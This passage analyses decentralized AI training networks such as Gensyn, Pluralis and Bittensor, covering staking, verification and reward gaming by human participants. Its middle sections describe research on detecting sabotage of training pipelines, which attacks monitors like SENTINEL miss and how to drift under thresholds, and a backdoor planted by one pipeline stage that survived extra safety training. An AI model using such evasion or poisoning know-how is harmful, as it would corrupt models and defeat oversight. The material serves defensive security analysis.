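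Gensyn's products in late 2026 have little to do with training. Its earlier test products, including a system in which many computers trained models together by reinforcement learning, are no longer maintained. Gensyn's current documentation states that "No official swarms are running at this time". Its present tools are for running finished models, sending messages between AI agents and trading on Delphi, a market where people bet on questions and AI models decide the outcomes.

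Gensyn says it has deployed Verde and RepOps in Judge, a system in which AI models make judgments that others can verify. So Verde is checking a finished model's evaluation of answers. Gensyn's *Reproducible Execution Environment (REE)* describes a separate tool that also relies on RepOps and lets anyone run a model and get a receipt with hashes of the model, prompt, settings and output.

A receipt alone proves little, because a cheat could invent an output and compute matching hashes for it. Ortega, Decker and Boneville, in *Introducing REE*, distinguish validating a receipt, which only checks that its parts are consistent, from verifying it, which means rerunning the whole job. They say a receipt "is not a lie detector", since it does not show whether the prompt was truthful. Verification does not require a second provider to be arranged in advance.

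"Stake" has another meaning on Delphi. In The Block's *a16z crypto-backed Gensyn launches Delphi, an AI-settled information markets platform*, Gensyn's Fielding says that traders lose their stake if their information is incorrect. That stake is a bet on the outcome, which an honest trader can lose, and it does not deter anyone from running the model dishonestly. If the person running the model had also bet $50,000 on the answer, that bet would be part of the outside gain.

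It is unclear whether Gensyn requires a deposit from the people who run models for Judge or Delphi. A June 2026 index of its documentation lists no page on staking or slashing, apart from the old *Litepaper*. The *Gensyn Staking* page on Staking Rewards, a site that tracks deposits on many networks, leaves the amount staked blank, which could mean that there are no stakes or that the site has no data. There is no confirmed case of Gensyn slashing a provider. Verde has therefore been tested as a way to produce the evidence needed for slashing, but not yet as a deterrent to real attackers.

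### Part ownership as a reward

Pluralis calls its approach Protocol Learning. Long (2025), in *A Third Path*, argues that volunteers will never supply enough computing power to train the most capable models, so contributors need a way to make money. Pluralis wants to give them part ownership of the model and a share of what people pay to use it. Someone with a good idea could then attract computing power without paying for it in advance.

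This works only if users have to go through the network. If one contributor could copy the finished model, they could use it privately or sell access more cheaply, and the other owners would lose their income. Long proposes keeping the model split among many participants during and after training, so that nobody ever holds all its parameters. He calls this an "unmaterializable" model.

Sybil identities make that hard to enforce. A newcomer to Node0 has to download the current parameters of the stage it joins. An attacker with an account at every stage could download all the parameters at about the same time and assemble a copy of the model. Long says the benefits depend on the network being able to enforce the property, but his essay does not explain how to stop one person from joining every stage.

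Long also does not propose taking shares away from dishonest contributors, but a network could do so, and a share would then serve as a deposit. This would suit people who own a gaming card but have no money for a stake, because they would earn the deposit by working.

Suppose a contributor owns 0.1 percent of a model that will be worth $1 million if the run succeeds, and the chance of success is 60 percent. The share is then worth $600 on average. If cheating saves the contributor $5 but carries a 4.5 percent chance of getting caught and losing the share, the expected loss is $27, which is more than the saving.

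Ownership would deter sloppy work much less if the network couldn't take the share away. If sloppy work saved the contributor $5 but lowered the model's value by $1,000, the contributor's share would lose only $1. An investor who owned 20 percent would lose $200, a good reason to be careful even without a penalty.

A newcomer has no share to lose. If the contributor earns the 0.1 percent evenly over 100 periods, its share is worth $6 after the first period and takes about 19 periods to reach the $111 needed to deter cheating that saves $5. Until then, the network would have to rely on the threat of a ban. A banned contributor would lose its future share, but the threat is weak if the contributor can return under a new name.

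A saboteur could almost ignore the threat of confiscation. If the attack ruins the run, every share becomes worthless, so the network has nothing of value to confiscate. The attacker loses shares that would have been worth $600, whether or not anyone identifies the attacker. By contrast, a $10,000 stake in a stable currency keeps its value when the run fails.

Someone who plants a hidden behavior wants people to use the model, so their share may become valuable. If contributors cannot sell their shares, the network could confiscate the planter's share when a user discovers the behavior a year later, whereas it would have returned a stake ten weeks after release. But the network would need to trace the behavior to the right account, and the discovery might lower the value of everyone's shares. A $600 share also would not change the decision of a planter who stands to gain $1 million from outside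 the network.

### What Pluralis has deployed

Node0's authorizer decided which computers could join the run. Snewin says the system used "a weak form of verification" that checked whether a participant was running the expected software. This could stop someone who made a careless change to the program. But correct code can still run on altered parameters, and if the check relied on a computer to report its own software, a modified program could fool it by sending the expected answer.

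Secure hardware can make such reports more trustworthy. Gensyn chose not to rely on it for Verde, partly because researchers have found weaknesses in early versions and partly because most graphics cards don't support it. A network that required it would exclude many of the gaming cards that Pluralis wants to use.

Snewin presents the code check as temporary. He expects Pluralis to add verification of the work at each stage and a way of combining updates that tolerates some malicious peers, or to solve the problem by similar means. He does not mention a stake or any plan for slashing.

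Agora, which followed Node0, did not yet have these defenses in May 2026. In the *Agora* documentation, Pluralis called protection against disruptive peers a known requirement but marked it "Future work: not yet implemented". The monitor that Dolatabadi and colleagues designed at Pluralis was therefore still a research proposal for Agora, and its evidence came from experiments in which the researchers controlled the attackers.

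## Experiments on catching a dishonest stage

Several teams have studied ways to catch a peer that corrupts a pipeline. The researchers controlled or simulated the attackers and paid or fined no one, so the results cannot show whether a penalty would have stopped anyone. They can help a network estimate how often a check exposes a given corruption, how long that takes and how often the check blames an honest peer. The deterrent effect of a penalty depends on these numbers. In the earlier example, a drop in detection power alone raised the required penalty from $111 to $10,000.

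### Rerunning the previous stage

Ersoy and colleagues credit Lu and colleagues with the first attack on pipeline training, published in 2024. Lu and colleagues fine-tuned existing language models split across six machines and let an attacker control one stage. The attacker flipped the signs of the stage's activations in the forward pass and sent random noise instead of gradients in the backward pass.

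Lu and colleagues measured the damage by perplexity, which describes how uncertain a model's predictions of the next piece of text are. A perplexity of 50 is equivalent to choosing among 50 equally likely options. For a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on web text, flipping activations at an attack rate of 70 percent raised perplexity from 53 to 3,226. Results at a rate of 30 percent were erratic. Perplexity reached 989 on web text, but on scientific abstracts the attacked model did better than the clean one, with a perplexity of 29 instead of 35. Lu and colleagues suspect that the clean models had trained for too long and overfitted. If so, the clean runs are a poor baseline for judging mild attacks.

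The defense gives each stage a copy of the previous stage's layers. For example, stage three sends stage four both its input and its output, and stage four runs the copied layers on that input and compares the result with the output. A dishonest peer at stage three could still invent an input and compute a matching output, so stage two also sends its own output directly to stage four. If that output differs from the input stage three reported, stage four raises an alert.

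Lu and colleagues call this a "100% detection strategy". They derive the figure from a logical argument and did not measure the detection rate separately in their experiments. The argument assumes that only one stage is malicious and that the first and last stages are honest. If the peers at stages three and four collude, the peer at stage three can send anything and the peer at stage four can stay silent about it.

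The copied layers are also subject to the rounding problem that RepOps was built to solve, and their parameters must match the originals after every update. If the stage-four peer downloads them from the stage-three peer, the copy will include any hidden change to stage three's layers.

An alert does not identify the culprit. The peer at stage three may have sent a corrupted output, or the peer at stage four may have raised a false alarm. Or the peer at stage two may have sent different outputs to stages three and four. Lu and colleagues rule out the last possibility by sending everything through a trusted central server, which leaves two suspects. If the network slashed one of them at random, it would punish the honest peer half the time. If it slashed both, it would punish an honest peer every time, and an attacker could raise false alarms to make its neighbor lose its stake.

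For deterrence, the detection power d should therefore count only the cases in which the network identifies the right peer. Lu and colleagues' server skips both suspects for that batch and continues training with the remaining stages, without punishing either suspect. In their tests on web text, the 1.5-billion-parameter model finished with a perplexity of 37 when attacked with this defense in place, compared with 2,435 without it. The defended model even beat the clean one, perhaps because skipping layers reduced overfitting.

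The main drawback is that the network does all the work twice. Dolatabadi and colleagues put throughput with full duplication at 6,483 tokens per second, compared with 12,966 for their method. They present the comparison as conceptual, and the first figure is exactly half the second, so the comparison is a calculation rather than a speed test.

### Comparing each peer with a running average

Dolatabadi and colleagues designed their monitor, SENTINEL, to avoid this duplication. They place trusted computers called verifiers between the stages and send all activations and gradients through them. A verifier doesn't know what a peer should have sent. Instead, it keeps a running average, m, of what the peers at that stage have been sending:

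m ← βm + (1 − β) × (average of this step's blocks).

For activations, β is 0.9. If one number in m is 2.0 and the peers' average for this step is 3.0, the new value is 2.1. This running average m therefore follows gradual changes in the model, but a single strange batch barely affects it. When Dolatabadi and colleagues compared peers only with the current step's average, 77 percent of the peers they banned in one test were honest.

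The verifier measures how far each peer's block is from m in four ways, including the average difference between the numbers and the share of numbers with the opposite sign. It flags a peer if any of these distances is unusual. Suppose the median distance is 10 and the middle half of recent distances lies between 9 and 11, a range of 2. With the conventional multiplier of 1.5, the verifier allows a gap of 1.5 × 2 = 3 on either side of the median, so it flags any distance of 7 or less, or 13 or more. It then adjusts the multiplier to keep false alarms below a target, such as 1 percent.

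Even a 1 percent false alarm rate could be too high. Under the points system described earlier, an honest peer that triggers false alarms at random in 1 percent of steps would be banned after about 900 steps on average. The experiments ran the monitor for about 4,000 steps, often without banning any honest peers, so the actual rate must have been much lower.

The main experiments trained a 0.6-billion-parameter model with 128 workers, eight at each of 16 stages. For the first 1,000 steps, all of them were honest, which gave the verifiers a reliable baseline. After that, a quarter of the workers at each attacked stage were malicious, and a quarter of those attacked at any one time. A clean run ended with a loss of 3.82. The results depended heavily on the type of corruption:

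| What the attackers sent | Attackers caught | Share of bans that hit honest peers | Average steps until a ban | Final loss with SENTINEL | Final loss without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activations of all zeros | 100% | 0% | 6.5 | 3.81 | 11.76 |
| Activations from 100 steps earlier | 100% | 11% | 13 | 3.84 | 7.68 |
| Activations with 30% of signs flipped | 100% | 11% | 71 | 3.84 | 4.57 |
| Activations with added noise | 92% | 15% | 15 | 3.83 | 3.89 |
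| Random gradients | 100% | 0% | 1 | 3.82 | 9.60 |
| Gradients replaced with subtle noise | 79% | 0% | 211 | 3.94 | 4.18 |
| Gradients with all signs flipped | 0% | – | – | 3.89 | 3.89 |
| Gradients with 1% of signs flipped | 0% | – | – | 3.99 | 3.98 |

These are good results against a free rider. A peer that sends zeros saves about 6.5 steps of work before the network bans it, so a penalty worth more than that is enough to deter it. A modest registration fee could deter it without any stake. Occasional audits would be much less useful against sabotage, because Dolatabadi and colleagues found that some attacks can damage training within a few steps.

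In a harder test, three of the eight workers at each attacked stage were malicious, and each used a randomly chosen attack. On one dataset, SENTINEL caught 92 percent of the attackers, but 16 percent of its bans hit honest peers. These percentages correspond to 36 of 39 attackers caught and seven honest peers banned. The percentages for two other datasets correspond to eight and three honest peers banned. If each ban had also cost the peer a $10,000 stake, honest peers would have lost a total of $30,000 to $80,000 in a single short run, depending on the dataset.

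The 92 percent is also an average over attacks chosen at random. A real attacker would choose the corruption that is hardest to catch, so the network should base its penalty on the lowest d in the table. The lowest d is zero, for flipped gradient signs, and no stake can deter an attack that the network never detects.

### How well the monitor scales

SENTINEL's settings did not always carry over to larger models. When 176 workers trained a 4-billion-parameter model, SENTINEL caught 69 percent of the attackers, and 5 percent of the peers it banned were honest. The final loss was 3.71, compared with 3.67 for a run without attackers.

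In a test with a 1.2-billion-parameter model, the monitor caught every attacker that sent old activations, but only 37.5 percent of the peers it banned were attackers. Attackers made up the same share of the workers at each attacked stage, so the bans were no more accurate than picking workers there at random. The monitor caught none of the attackers that added noise to their activations. Dolatabadi and colleagues had not tuned it extensively for this model and acknowledge that it needs to produce fewer false positives.

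The monitor also needs an honest majority at every stage. If the network assigns peers to stages at random, Dolatabadi and colleagues prove that every stage has one with probability at least 1 − ε as long as the number of attackers, b, satisfies

b ≤ nS/2 − S√((n/2) × ln(S/ε)),

where S is the number of stages and n the number of peers at each. For 16 stages with 100 peers each and ε = 0.01, the network can tolerate 492 attackers among 1,600 peers, or about 31 percent. With eight peers per stage, as in the main experiments, the right side is negative, so the formula offers no guarantee. It also doesn't apply if attackers can choose their stage, or keep rejoining until they get the one they want.

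Whoever runs the verifiers must be honest. Dolatabadi and colleagues expect the network's coordinator to run them on the computers that already carry data between stages. They estimate that each of these computers costs about $0.15 an hour, compared with $1.21 for a worker with a graphics card. The verifiers are cheap, but participants must trust the coordinator, much as IOTA's miners trust the orchestrator.

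### Corruptions that stay below the threshold

SENTINEL probably misses flipped gradient signs because gradients vary widely from batch to batch. If a number in the running average is close to zero, an honest peer's value of 0.3 and a flipped value of −0.3 are about equally far from it. Activations have more stable patterns, so a flipped sign is easier to detect.

Dolatabadi and colleagues argue that undetected attacks do little harm. They prove that if fewer than half the workers at each stage are malicious and their corruptions stay below the alarm threshold, training still settles near a stationary point, where small changes to the parameters no longer lower the loss. The possible distance from that point is proportional to the threshold. More than 75 experiments broadly support their argument, since SENTINEL was much more reliable at catching the attacks that raised the loss most than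 at catching weaker ones.

Still, the harm was not negligible. Flipping 1 percent of the gradient signs raised the final loss from 3.82 to 3.99, or the perplexity from 46 to 54. Only a quarter of the attackers were active at any one time, and the monitor never caught any of them. That much damage might be enough for a saboteur who wanted to make the model worse without being noticed and still get paid.

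The proof also assumes a fixed threshold, whereas SENTINEL adjusts its threshold during training. An attacker could try to exploit this by changing its output slowly. Dolatabadi and colleagues tested attackers that knew how the monitor worked, kept their own running averages and drifted toward a target. SENTINEL caught all of them, but the attack was severe. On activations, it raised the loss to 7.78 without the monitor. The test is therefore weak evidence that SENTINEL would catch an attacker who makes only small changes to stay below the threshold.

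### A planted behavior that barely changes the loss

Tampering that barely affects the loss can still do harm. The loss is an average over ordinary text, which may almost never contain the trigger for a planted behavior. If the trigger occurs in one text in a million and raises the loss on that text by 5, the average loss rises by only 0.000005. A model could therefore be very close to the best possible loss and still contain the behavior. Dolatabadi and colleagues concentrate on attacks that disrupt training and list backdoors as a separate threat.

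The backdoor experiment by Ersoy and colleagues shows how large the difference can be. The attack barely moved the validation loss, and their 1-billion-parameter model still learned its intended task, conversations about finance. The attacker succeeded without being able to directly read the model's input or output text.

Ersoy and colleagues then gave the finished model more safety training, using good answers to prompts from the same collection as their test prompts. The trigger still worked on more than 60 percent of harmful requests, down from 94 percent. An organizer relying on this step would have removed only about a third of the effect.

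The experiment used a small model, and the attacker was the only peer at its stage, so no honest copies diluted its changes. The attacker also knew which model the run would start from and which layers it would hold. Ersoy and colleagues tested no monitoring or recomputation during training, so it is unclear whether SENTINEL would have flagged this attacker. The altered layers might have produced activations unlike those of honest peers, but a change that barely affects the loss might stay below the alarm threshold.

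### Tracing high losses back to a miner

CLASP, which Quinque and colleagues proposed for IOTA, compares losses to find bad miners. The orchestrator sends each training sample along a random path, with one miner at each layer, and records the path and the resulting loss. For each miner, it then averages the losses of all the samples that miner processed. A miner that corrupts its activations should have an unusually high average.

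Quinque and colleagues tested the idea in a toy simulation with five layers and five miners in each. The simulation used no model and drew each sample's loss from a normal distribution with a mean of 4.5 and a standard deviation of 0.2. If the sample's path included a bad miner, both numbers rose by 10 percent, to 4.95 and 0.22. The bad miners stood out clearly. Quinque and colleagues expect real corruption to raise the loss by more than 10 percent, but they assumed the increase in the simulation rather than measuring it.

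If there is one bad miner, its average works out to 4.95. The other miners in its layer never share a sample with it, so they average 4.5. Miners in the other four layers share a fifth of their samples with it and average 4.59. Honest miners in the bad miner's layer therefore have slightly lower averages than everyone else, which makes the bad miner even easier to spot.

How many samples this takes depends on the size of the effect. The average of N samples has a standard error of 0.2/√N, which is roughly how far it strays from the true mean by chance. For a rise in loss of Δ to equal three standard errors, CLASP needs

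N = (3 × 0.2 / Δ)².

In the toy simulation, Δ is 0.45, so two samples are enough to catch a dishonest miner. Catching a miner that raises the loss by 0.001 takes 360,000 samples. With five miners in each layer, the network has to process 1.8 million samples before each miner has handled that many. At 4,000 tokens per sample, that is 7.2 billion tokens, more than six times as many as the Orion-100B run covered.

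Even then, d is only about one half. If the true rise is exactly three standard errors and CLASP flags anything above that threshold, random variation will put the measured average below it half the time. Catching about 98 percent of such miners would take a million samples from each.

CLASP would need 14.4 billion samples per miner to detect the rare trigger from the earlier example, which raised the average loss by 0.000005. If the training text never contains the trigger and the loss on ordinary text stays the same, CLASP gets no signal, however long the run lasts.

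CLASP has a similar problem with corrupted gradients. The last miner in the path computes the loss before the backward pass begins, so a miner that sends correct activations and false gradients doesn't raise the loss of that sample. The false gradients instead damage the parameters of miners in earlier layers. Later samples that pass through those miners then have higher losses, so CLASP could flag those miners instead of the dishonest one.

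Quinque and colleagues also assume that nobody can falsify the recorded losses and that miners in different layers do not coordinate. An attacker with accounts in several layers could violate both assumptions by having its miner in the last layer report low losses for samples that its other miners corrupted. Quinque and colleagues suggest that validators could recompute the losses from compressed copies of the model's predictions. This would expose false reports, provided the predictions were genuine.

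### When a flag justifies confiscation

A statistical flag shows that a peer's results were unusual. The cause could be fraud, failing memory, outdated parameters, an unusually difficult batch or bad data from another peer. More samples can make it clearer that a difference exists, but they cannot show whether the peer's owner intended it.

Repeated checks also produce false alarms by chance. If honest losses follow the normal distribution in the toy simulation, a limit of three standard errors flags an honest peer about once in 740 tests. A network that tested 330 honest peers every day for 40 days would expect about 18 false alarms. Confiscating $10,000 each time would take almost $180,000 from honest peers. A limit of five standard errors would almost eliminate false alarms, but CLASP would need nearly three times as many samples to detect the same corruption with the same power.

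SENTINEL does better when there are no attackers. It banned none of the 128 workers in its main no-attack test, though this is still consistent with a true rate of about 2 percent of honest workers banned per run. With a $10,000 stake, a 2 percent risk of losing it would cost an honest peer $200 on average, or 100 periods of profit at $2 each.

A flag from SENTINEL or CLASP could therefore justify excluding a peer, at least temporarily, but not confiscating its stake. The network has to protect the run before anyone can establish exactly what happened, and it can correct a wrongful exclusion by readmitting the peer and paying what it would have earned. SENTINEL already takes a similar precaution when it flags a block of activations, sending a running average of past gradients back through the affected path so that earlier stages do not train on the bad result.

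Even a deviation large enough for an immediate ban does not prove fraud, because a software error can also produce enormous numbers.

Confiscation needs evidence about the peer's own calculation. The alert in Lu and colleagues' design could lead to such evidence if peers signed every block they sent and committed to their parameters in advance. A referee could then rerun stage three on the signed input, as in Verde, and determine whether stage three or stage four was at fault. A mismatch under exact recomputation would prove that the calculation was wrong, but faulty hardware could still be the cause. Slashing on this evidence would therefore punish a proven error whether or not the peer intended it.

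Statistical flags can help the network decide whose work to recompute. That would save a lot of money when catching free riders and crude saboteurs, because the network could mostly check suspicious peers. A peer planting a behavior in the model may never look suspicious, so the network would also have to recompute the work of randomly chosen peers, including the parameter updates of those whose outputs look normal.

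## Reward gaming seen in live networks

Researchers programmed the attackers in those experiments, but participants on live networks choose their own tactics and earn tokens when those tactics work. The people who run Bittensor and its subnets have described several cases of reward gaming, nearly all involving participants who wanted more pay.

### Miners who held back their best models

Before Subnet 9 became IOTA, it was a contest in which each miner trained a complete model and published it on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models. Validators measured how well each model predicted text. They drew a new random sample from a huge public collection each time so that miners could not memorize the answers. Macrocosmos' *LLM pretraining* (2024) estimates that miners earned about $5 million in roughly the first nine months.

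Nearly all of that money, about 96 percent according to Macrocosmos, went to whoever had the best model. Validators compared the models in pairs on many batches of text and calculated R, the share of comparisons each model won. A miner's pay was proportional to e^(R/0.01). If the best model won 60 percent of its comparisons and the runner-up won 56 percent, the leader earned e⁴, or about 55 times as much.

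Anyone could download the leading model, so a lazy miner could change it very slightly and submit it as new work. A tiny improvement, perhaps a lucky one, would then have taken almost all the pay. To prevent this, Macrocosmos required a newer model to beat an older one by at least 0.5 percent:

P_new < 0.995 × P_old,

where P is perplexity. The subnet's best 7-billion-parameter model had a perplexity of 8.593, so a challenger needed less than 8.550. A copier who missed that mark earned almost nothing but had no deposit to lose.

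The contest also gave the leader a reason to hide better models, a practice Macrocosmos calls model hoarding. Publishing an improved model would bring the leader no extra money, because the leader already collects nearly everything, and would give rivals a better starting point. The leader therefore does best to wait until a rival catches up. Macrocosmos acknowledged that a miner's ideal strategy was to keep one model at the top of the leaderboard and several better ones unpublished. It called this a design flaw, but did not say how many miners did it or how it found out.

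Hoarding broke no rule, so Macrocosmos had nothing to punish and changed the contest instead. In August 2024 it opened a parallel competition with a threshold of 0.1 percent, and it planned another threshold that would shrink over time. A lower threshold makes it easier for rivals to overtake the leader, which gives the leader more reason to publish, but it also makes copying easier. At 0.5 percent, a copier had to lower a perplexity of 8.593 by 0.043, but at 0.1 percent a drop of 0.009 was enough.

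*A Dive into Bittensor's Decentralized Training Subnets* (Kassab and Bloomberg, 2024) reports that Subnet 9 had only six miners left by December 2024, and that valuable know-how often stayed with the winners. Subnet 29, which started from a copy of Subnet 9's code but spread its rewards more widely, had 16 miners. The two subnets differed in other ways too, so this is only weak evidence that Subnet 9's reward rule drove miners away.

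Macrocosmos now lists hoarding among the problems it built IOTA to solve. A pipeline miner holds only one stage, so it has no complete model to hoard.

### Models built for the test

The miners in the contest had little reason to care about anything the validators did not measure. Macrocosmos published perplexities for the subnet's best 7-billion-parameter model and two well-known models of similar size. Lower numbers are better, and the validators scored miners on FineWeb-Edu:

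| Model | WikiText-103 | Falcon RefinedWeb | FineWeb-Edu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subnet 9's best | 7.08 | 13.65 | 8.59 |
| Falcon-7B | 6.56 | 11.06 | 9.94 |
| Mistral-7B | 4.93 | 9.11 | 7.18 |

Macrocosmos concluded that its miners had matched Falcon-7B on every test, but in its own figures they were ahead only on the text that determined their pay. The miners had trained for the test they knew was coming, which was not cheating, and Macrocosmos conceded that they had no incentive to use other data. It planned to add more tests, and a few months later Kassab and Bloomberg reported that the subnet was starting to use more datasets.

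Macrocosmos also knew of a more hostile tactic, which undermined the contest's aim of letting every miner build on the best published model. A miner could alter a model's parameters so that it still predicted text almost as well as before but could not be trained further. In one version the gradients became too small for the model to learn, and in the other they became large enough to wreck it. The score hardly changed because the validators tested only the model's predictions.

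Macrocosmos did not say how often miners did this or mention any penalty. It said it was using monitoring and red-teaming, in which staff play the attacker, to find such models. In a Halloween post, it promised readers more of the "trick-or-treat tactics" that miners were using on the subnet.

Of these cases, the altered models are the closest to a planted behavior, because the harm is in the parameters and the score doesn't measure it. But a miner who made a model unsuitable for further training did so to keep rivals from catching up and protect its own pay, so people who only want money may still do damage if it is profitable.

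In March 2025, Macrocosmos warned that a complex scoring method is more likely to be exploited. That warning applies to IOTA, whose rules now combine several tests of a miner's activations. A miner who cannot pass all of them honestly can look for the one that is easiest to cheat.

### Validators who copied scores

Validators have also found ways to earn more for less work. Testing miners properly takes computing power and staff time, but anyone can read the scores that other validators post on the chain. *Weight Copying in Bittensor* (2024), by Opentensor, the organization behind the network, reports that some validators had stopped testing miners and were copying those scores. Miners on Subnet 3 can similarly copy each other's updates, so Gauntlet gives each miner its own data.

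A copier can earn more than an honest validator even before counting the money it saves. Suppose three honest validators with equal stakes test the same miner. Tests vary, so the validators score it 0.46, 0.50 and 0.54, and Yuma consensus accepts 0.50. A copier who waits for the three results and then submits 0.50 matches the consensus, while two of the honest validators don't and earn less. Bittensor's *The Weight Copying Problem* reports that many large copiers used this strategy and earned more per staked token than any single honest validator.

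If many validators copy other validators' scores, only a few test the miners. Bad miners then keep their pay for longer, and good newcomers have to wait for recognition.

Punishing individual copiers would be risky because an honest validator can look like one. Opentensor gives the example of a validator with a slow connection, whose scores always arrive after everyone else's. It therefore proposed commit-reveal, which hides new scores until copying them would be less useful. Each validator first posts a hash of its scores combined with a random number. After the deadline, it posts the scores and the random number. If they match the hash, the chain accepts the scores, and otherwise it keeps the validator's previous ones. Without the random number, a validator whose scores had not changed would post the same hash again, and a copier could recognize it.

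Taostats' *Commit Reveal 3.0* describes a later version, launched in December 2024, that encrypts the scores for a set period. A copier can then use only old scores, and loses pay if the miners' results have since changed.

Opentensor tested the idea by simulation, using real scores and stakes from 30 subnets. It added an imaginary copier with 5 percent of the stake on each subnet and hid new scores for up to about 23 hours. On 20 subnets, a long enough delay reduced the copier's earnings per staked token below those of the median validator. No delay tested did so on the other ten, which included Subnet 9, then still running its contest. The same model could lead that contest for days, which is probably why day-old scores were still nearly correct. Bittensor's documentation now warns that commit-reveal works only if miners' results change during the delay.

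Copying remained worthwhile on the other 20 subnets too. Suppose the median validator earns 100 tokens on a given stake and a copier earns 95. The copier would lose its delegators, who could earn more elsewhere. But if it delegated its own stake to an honest validator, it would keep only 82 tokens after paying an 18 percent commission. The simulated copier's earnings never fell that low on any subnet, so Opentensor expected some copying to continue. Opentensor also cautioned that long delays slow the recognition of new miners, who might lose their places before validators had rated them properly.

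Taostats' *Weight Copying* reports that some subnets had also begun to block copiers' access to data. TrustedStake, a company that manages staked tokens, claims in TAO Daily's *TrustedStake Pledges to Fight Weight Copying* that the difference in returns between copiers and honest validators is now negligible. The company credits both the network's defenses and its own product, so it has an interest in making this claim. Even if the claim is right, a copier that earns the same as an honest validator still profits more, because it hasn't paid for any testing.

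Opentensor also suggested occasionally testing validators with miners' work whose quality the network already knows. If one task in a hundred were such a test, the penalty for failing it would have to be about a hundred times what a validator gains by skipping a task. This is the earlier deterrence inequality, with the testing rate as the audit probability. Opentensor left the idea for future research, so the penalty for copying is still that the validator receives a smaller share of the rewards.

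### Who holds the stake, and who gets the rewards

Validators' stakes determine which scores count, so it matters how many people hold those stakes. *Bittensor Protocol* (Lui and Sun, 2025) examines 6.7 million daily records from all 64 subnets between March 2023 and February 2025, covering the stake, reward and performance rating of 121,567 wallets.

On the median subnet, the richest 1 percent of wallets held about 90 percent of the stake, partly because the many miners do not need to stake anything. Among validators alone, the median was still 66 percent. On more than half the subnets, fewer than 1 percent of wallets held a majority of the stake, so their owners could have decided together what every miner earned. Lui and Sun do not report that any did so.

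They also calculated how closely stake, reward and performance were related. A correlation of 1 means that two numbers rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means that they have no such relationship:

| Correlation | Validators | Miners |
|---|---|---|
| Stake and reward | 0.80 to 0.95 | 0.50 to 0.80 |
| Performance and reward | about 0.50 | 0.10 to 0.30 |
| Stake and performance | 0.45 to 0.65 | about 0 |

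Lui and Sun conclude that stake determines rewards far more than quality does. This is expected for validators, because the network deliberately pays them according to stake. The result for miners is harder to interpret, because the payment formula in Lui and Sun's appendix does not include a miner's stake. High rewards may instead lead to large stakes, since a miner who earns a lot and leaves the tokens staked will accumulate a large stake.

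The performance rating is also flawed. For miners, it measures how much validators agree, and validators who copy each other agree closely without having tested anything. The records are therefore good evidence that a few wallets hold most of the stake, but much weaker evidence that the network pays miners for stake instead of quality.

Lui and Sun propose making a takeover harder by ignoring any part of a wallet's stake above the 88th percentile. In their calculations, this raised the share of wallets needed for a majority from 1 or 2 percent to about 20 percent. But they applied the cap to data from a period when no owner had a reason to avoid it. Because the cap applies to each wallet separately, a large owner could get around it by dividing the same tokens among Sybil identities.

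### Covenant AI's departure and the price of a stake

Lui and Sun's data end the day before Bittensor introduced Dynamic TAO, an upgrade that lets the market influence how much of the network's main token, TAO, each subnet receives. Each subnet also has its own token, and its share of new TAO changes when people buy or sell that token. Future pay is part of what a miner loses when caught cheating, and it now depends partly on what investors do.

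These values can change quickly. During a dispute in April 2026, Covenant AI, which ran Subnet 3 and trained Covenant-72B there, announced that it was leaving Bittensor. The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026) reported that TAO fell from $338 to $285 within two hours. The Defiant's *TAO Tanks 20% as Major Subnet Developer Accuses Bittensor Founder* put the low at about $253.

A $10,000 stake in TAO posted just before the announcement would have been worth about $7,500 at that low. In the earlier example of a cheat who saves $5 a period and has a 0.05 percent chance of getting caught, the expected penalty would have dropped from $5.00 to $3.74, making cheating profitable again although neither the checks nor the peer had changed. A stake in Subnet 3's own token would have been even less stable. TAO Times' *Breaking of the Covenant* reports that the total value of those tokens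 had risen from $20 million to $100 million before the exit.

Covenant AI's founder, Sam Dare, also accused Bittensor's co-founder Jacob Steeves of suspending payments to its subnets and effectively controlling the three-person group that approves changes to the network. In The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit* (2026), Steeves replied, "I do not have the ability to suspend emissions". He said he had sold some of his subnet tokens, which affected the payments just as anyone else's sale would. The Block noted that he did not answer the claim about the group.

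That claim is still unproven. Even by Steeves's account, a large investor can reduce a subnet's payments by selling, and its miners then have less to lose by cheating. If Dare is right about the group, participants also have to trust one person not to change the penalties after they have joined.

Dare sold subnet tokens worth about 37,000 TAO, or roughly $10 million, within hours of his announcement, according to TAO Daily's *The Bittensor Schism*. Steeves responded by proposing to tie ownership of a subnet to tokens that the owner has locked up. Investors would see an owner unlock the tokens before selling them, so they could sell first. The proposal is similar to locking a peer's stake until the network has checked the peer's work, except that it protects investors against the people who run the subnet.

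### From gaming to sabotage

There is less evidence about reward gaming in pipelines. Cruz reports that IOTA's first public test was attacked, but the attackers may have been trying to earn tokens, cause damage, or both. IOTA now checks for faked work, which suggests that Macrocosmos at least expects some miners to try it.

Gaming tactics are likely to differ between networks because they depend on what each network pays for. A fixed reward per account would encourage people to open many accounts. A market that paid owners according to the graphics card they claimed to have would encourage them to lie about their hardware. Neither trick would have helped a miner in Subnet 9's contest, where only the best model earned much.

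The Bittensor cases show that participants study the scoring rule closely and that changing it can influence their behavior. The improvement threshold made slightly altered copies unprofitable, and commit-reveal reduced the gains from copied scores on many subnets. But these measures could only affect behavior that changed someone's score or pay. They did not make the leading miner publish its best model, and they gave nobody a reason to check whether a model could still be trained.

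The evidence also mostly concerns people who want to be paid. A miner stops copying when copying no longer pays, but a saboteur who stands to gain a lot outside the network may continue anyway. Gaming does show that some participants have the skill and patience to find weaknesses in a scoring rule, which an attacker would also need.

There are few reports of sabotage, and deterrence may be one reason. Slashing cannot have deterred miners on Bittensor's training subnets, because they post no deposit, but the cost of hardware, the registration fee and the loss of future pay may have kept some attackers away. It may also be that hardly anyone has been interested. A model with few users offers little to someone who wants to plant a behavior in it, and a small network may not be worth a rival's effort.

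Or the attacks may have happened without anyone noticing. Suppose a fraction a of open training runs come under attack, and organizers discover an attack with probability c. The chance that they find nothing in 30 runs is

(1 − a × c)³⁰.

If every attack would be discovered, 30 runs with no discovered attacks rule out an attack rate above about 10 percent, with 95 percent confidence. If only one attack in ten would be discovered, the same 30 runs rule out only rates above 95 percent. The chance of discovery could be very low for planted behaviors, because networks that score miners by loss do not check for them.

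Operators who do find sabotage also have a reason not to report it. News of Covenant AI's departure cut the price of TAO by about 15 percent in two hours, and an operator who holds the network's tokens would lose money if a report of sabotage had the same effect.

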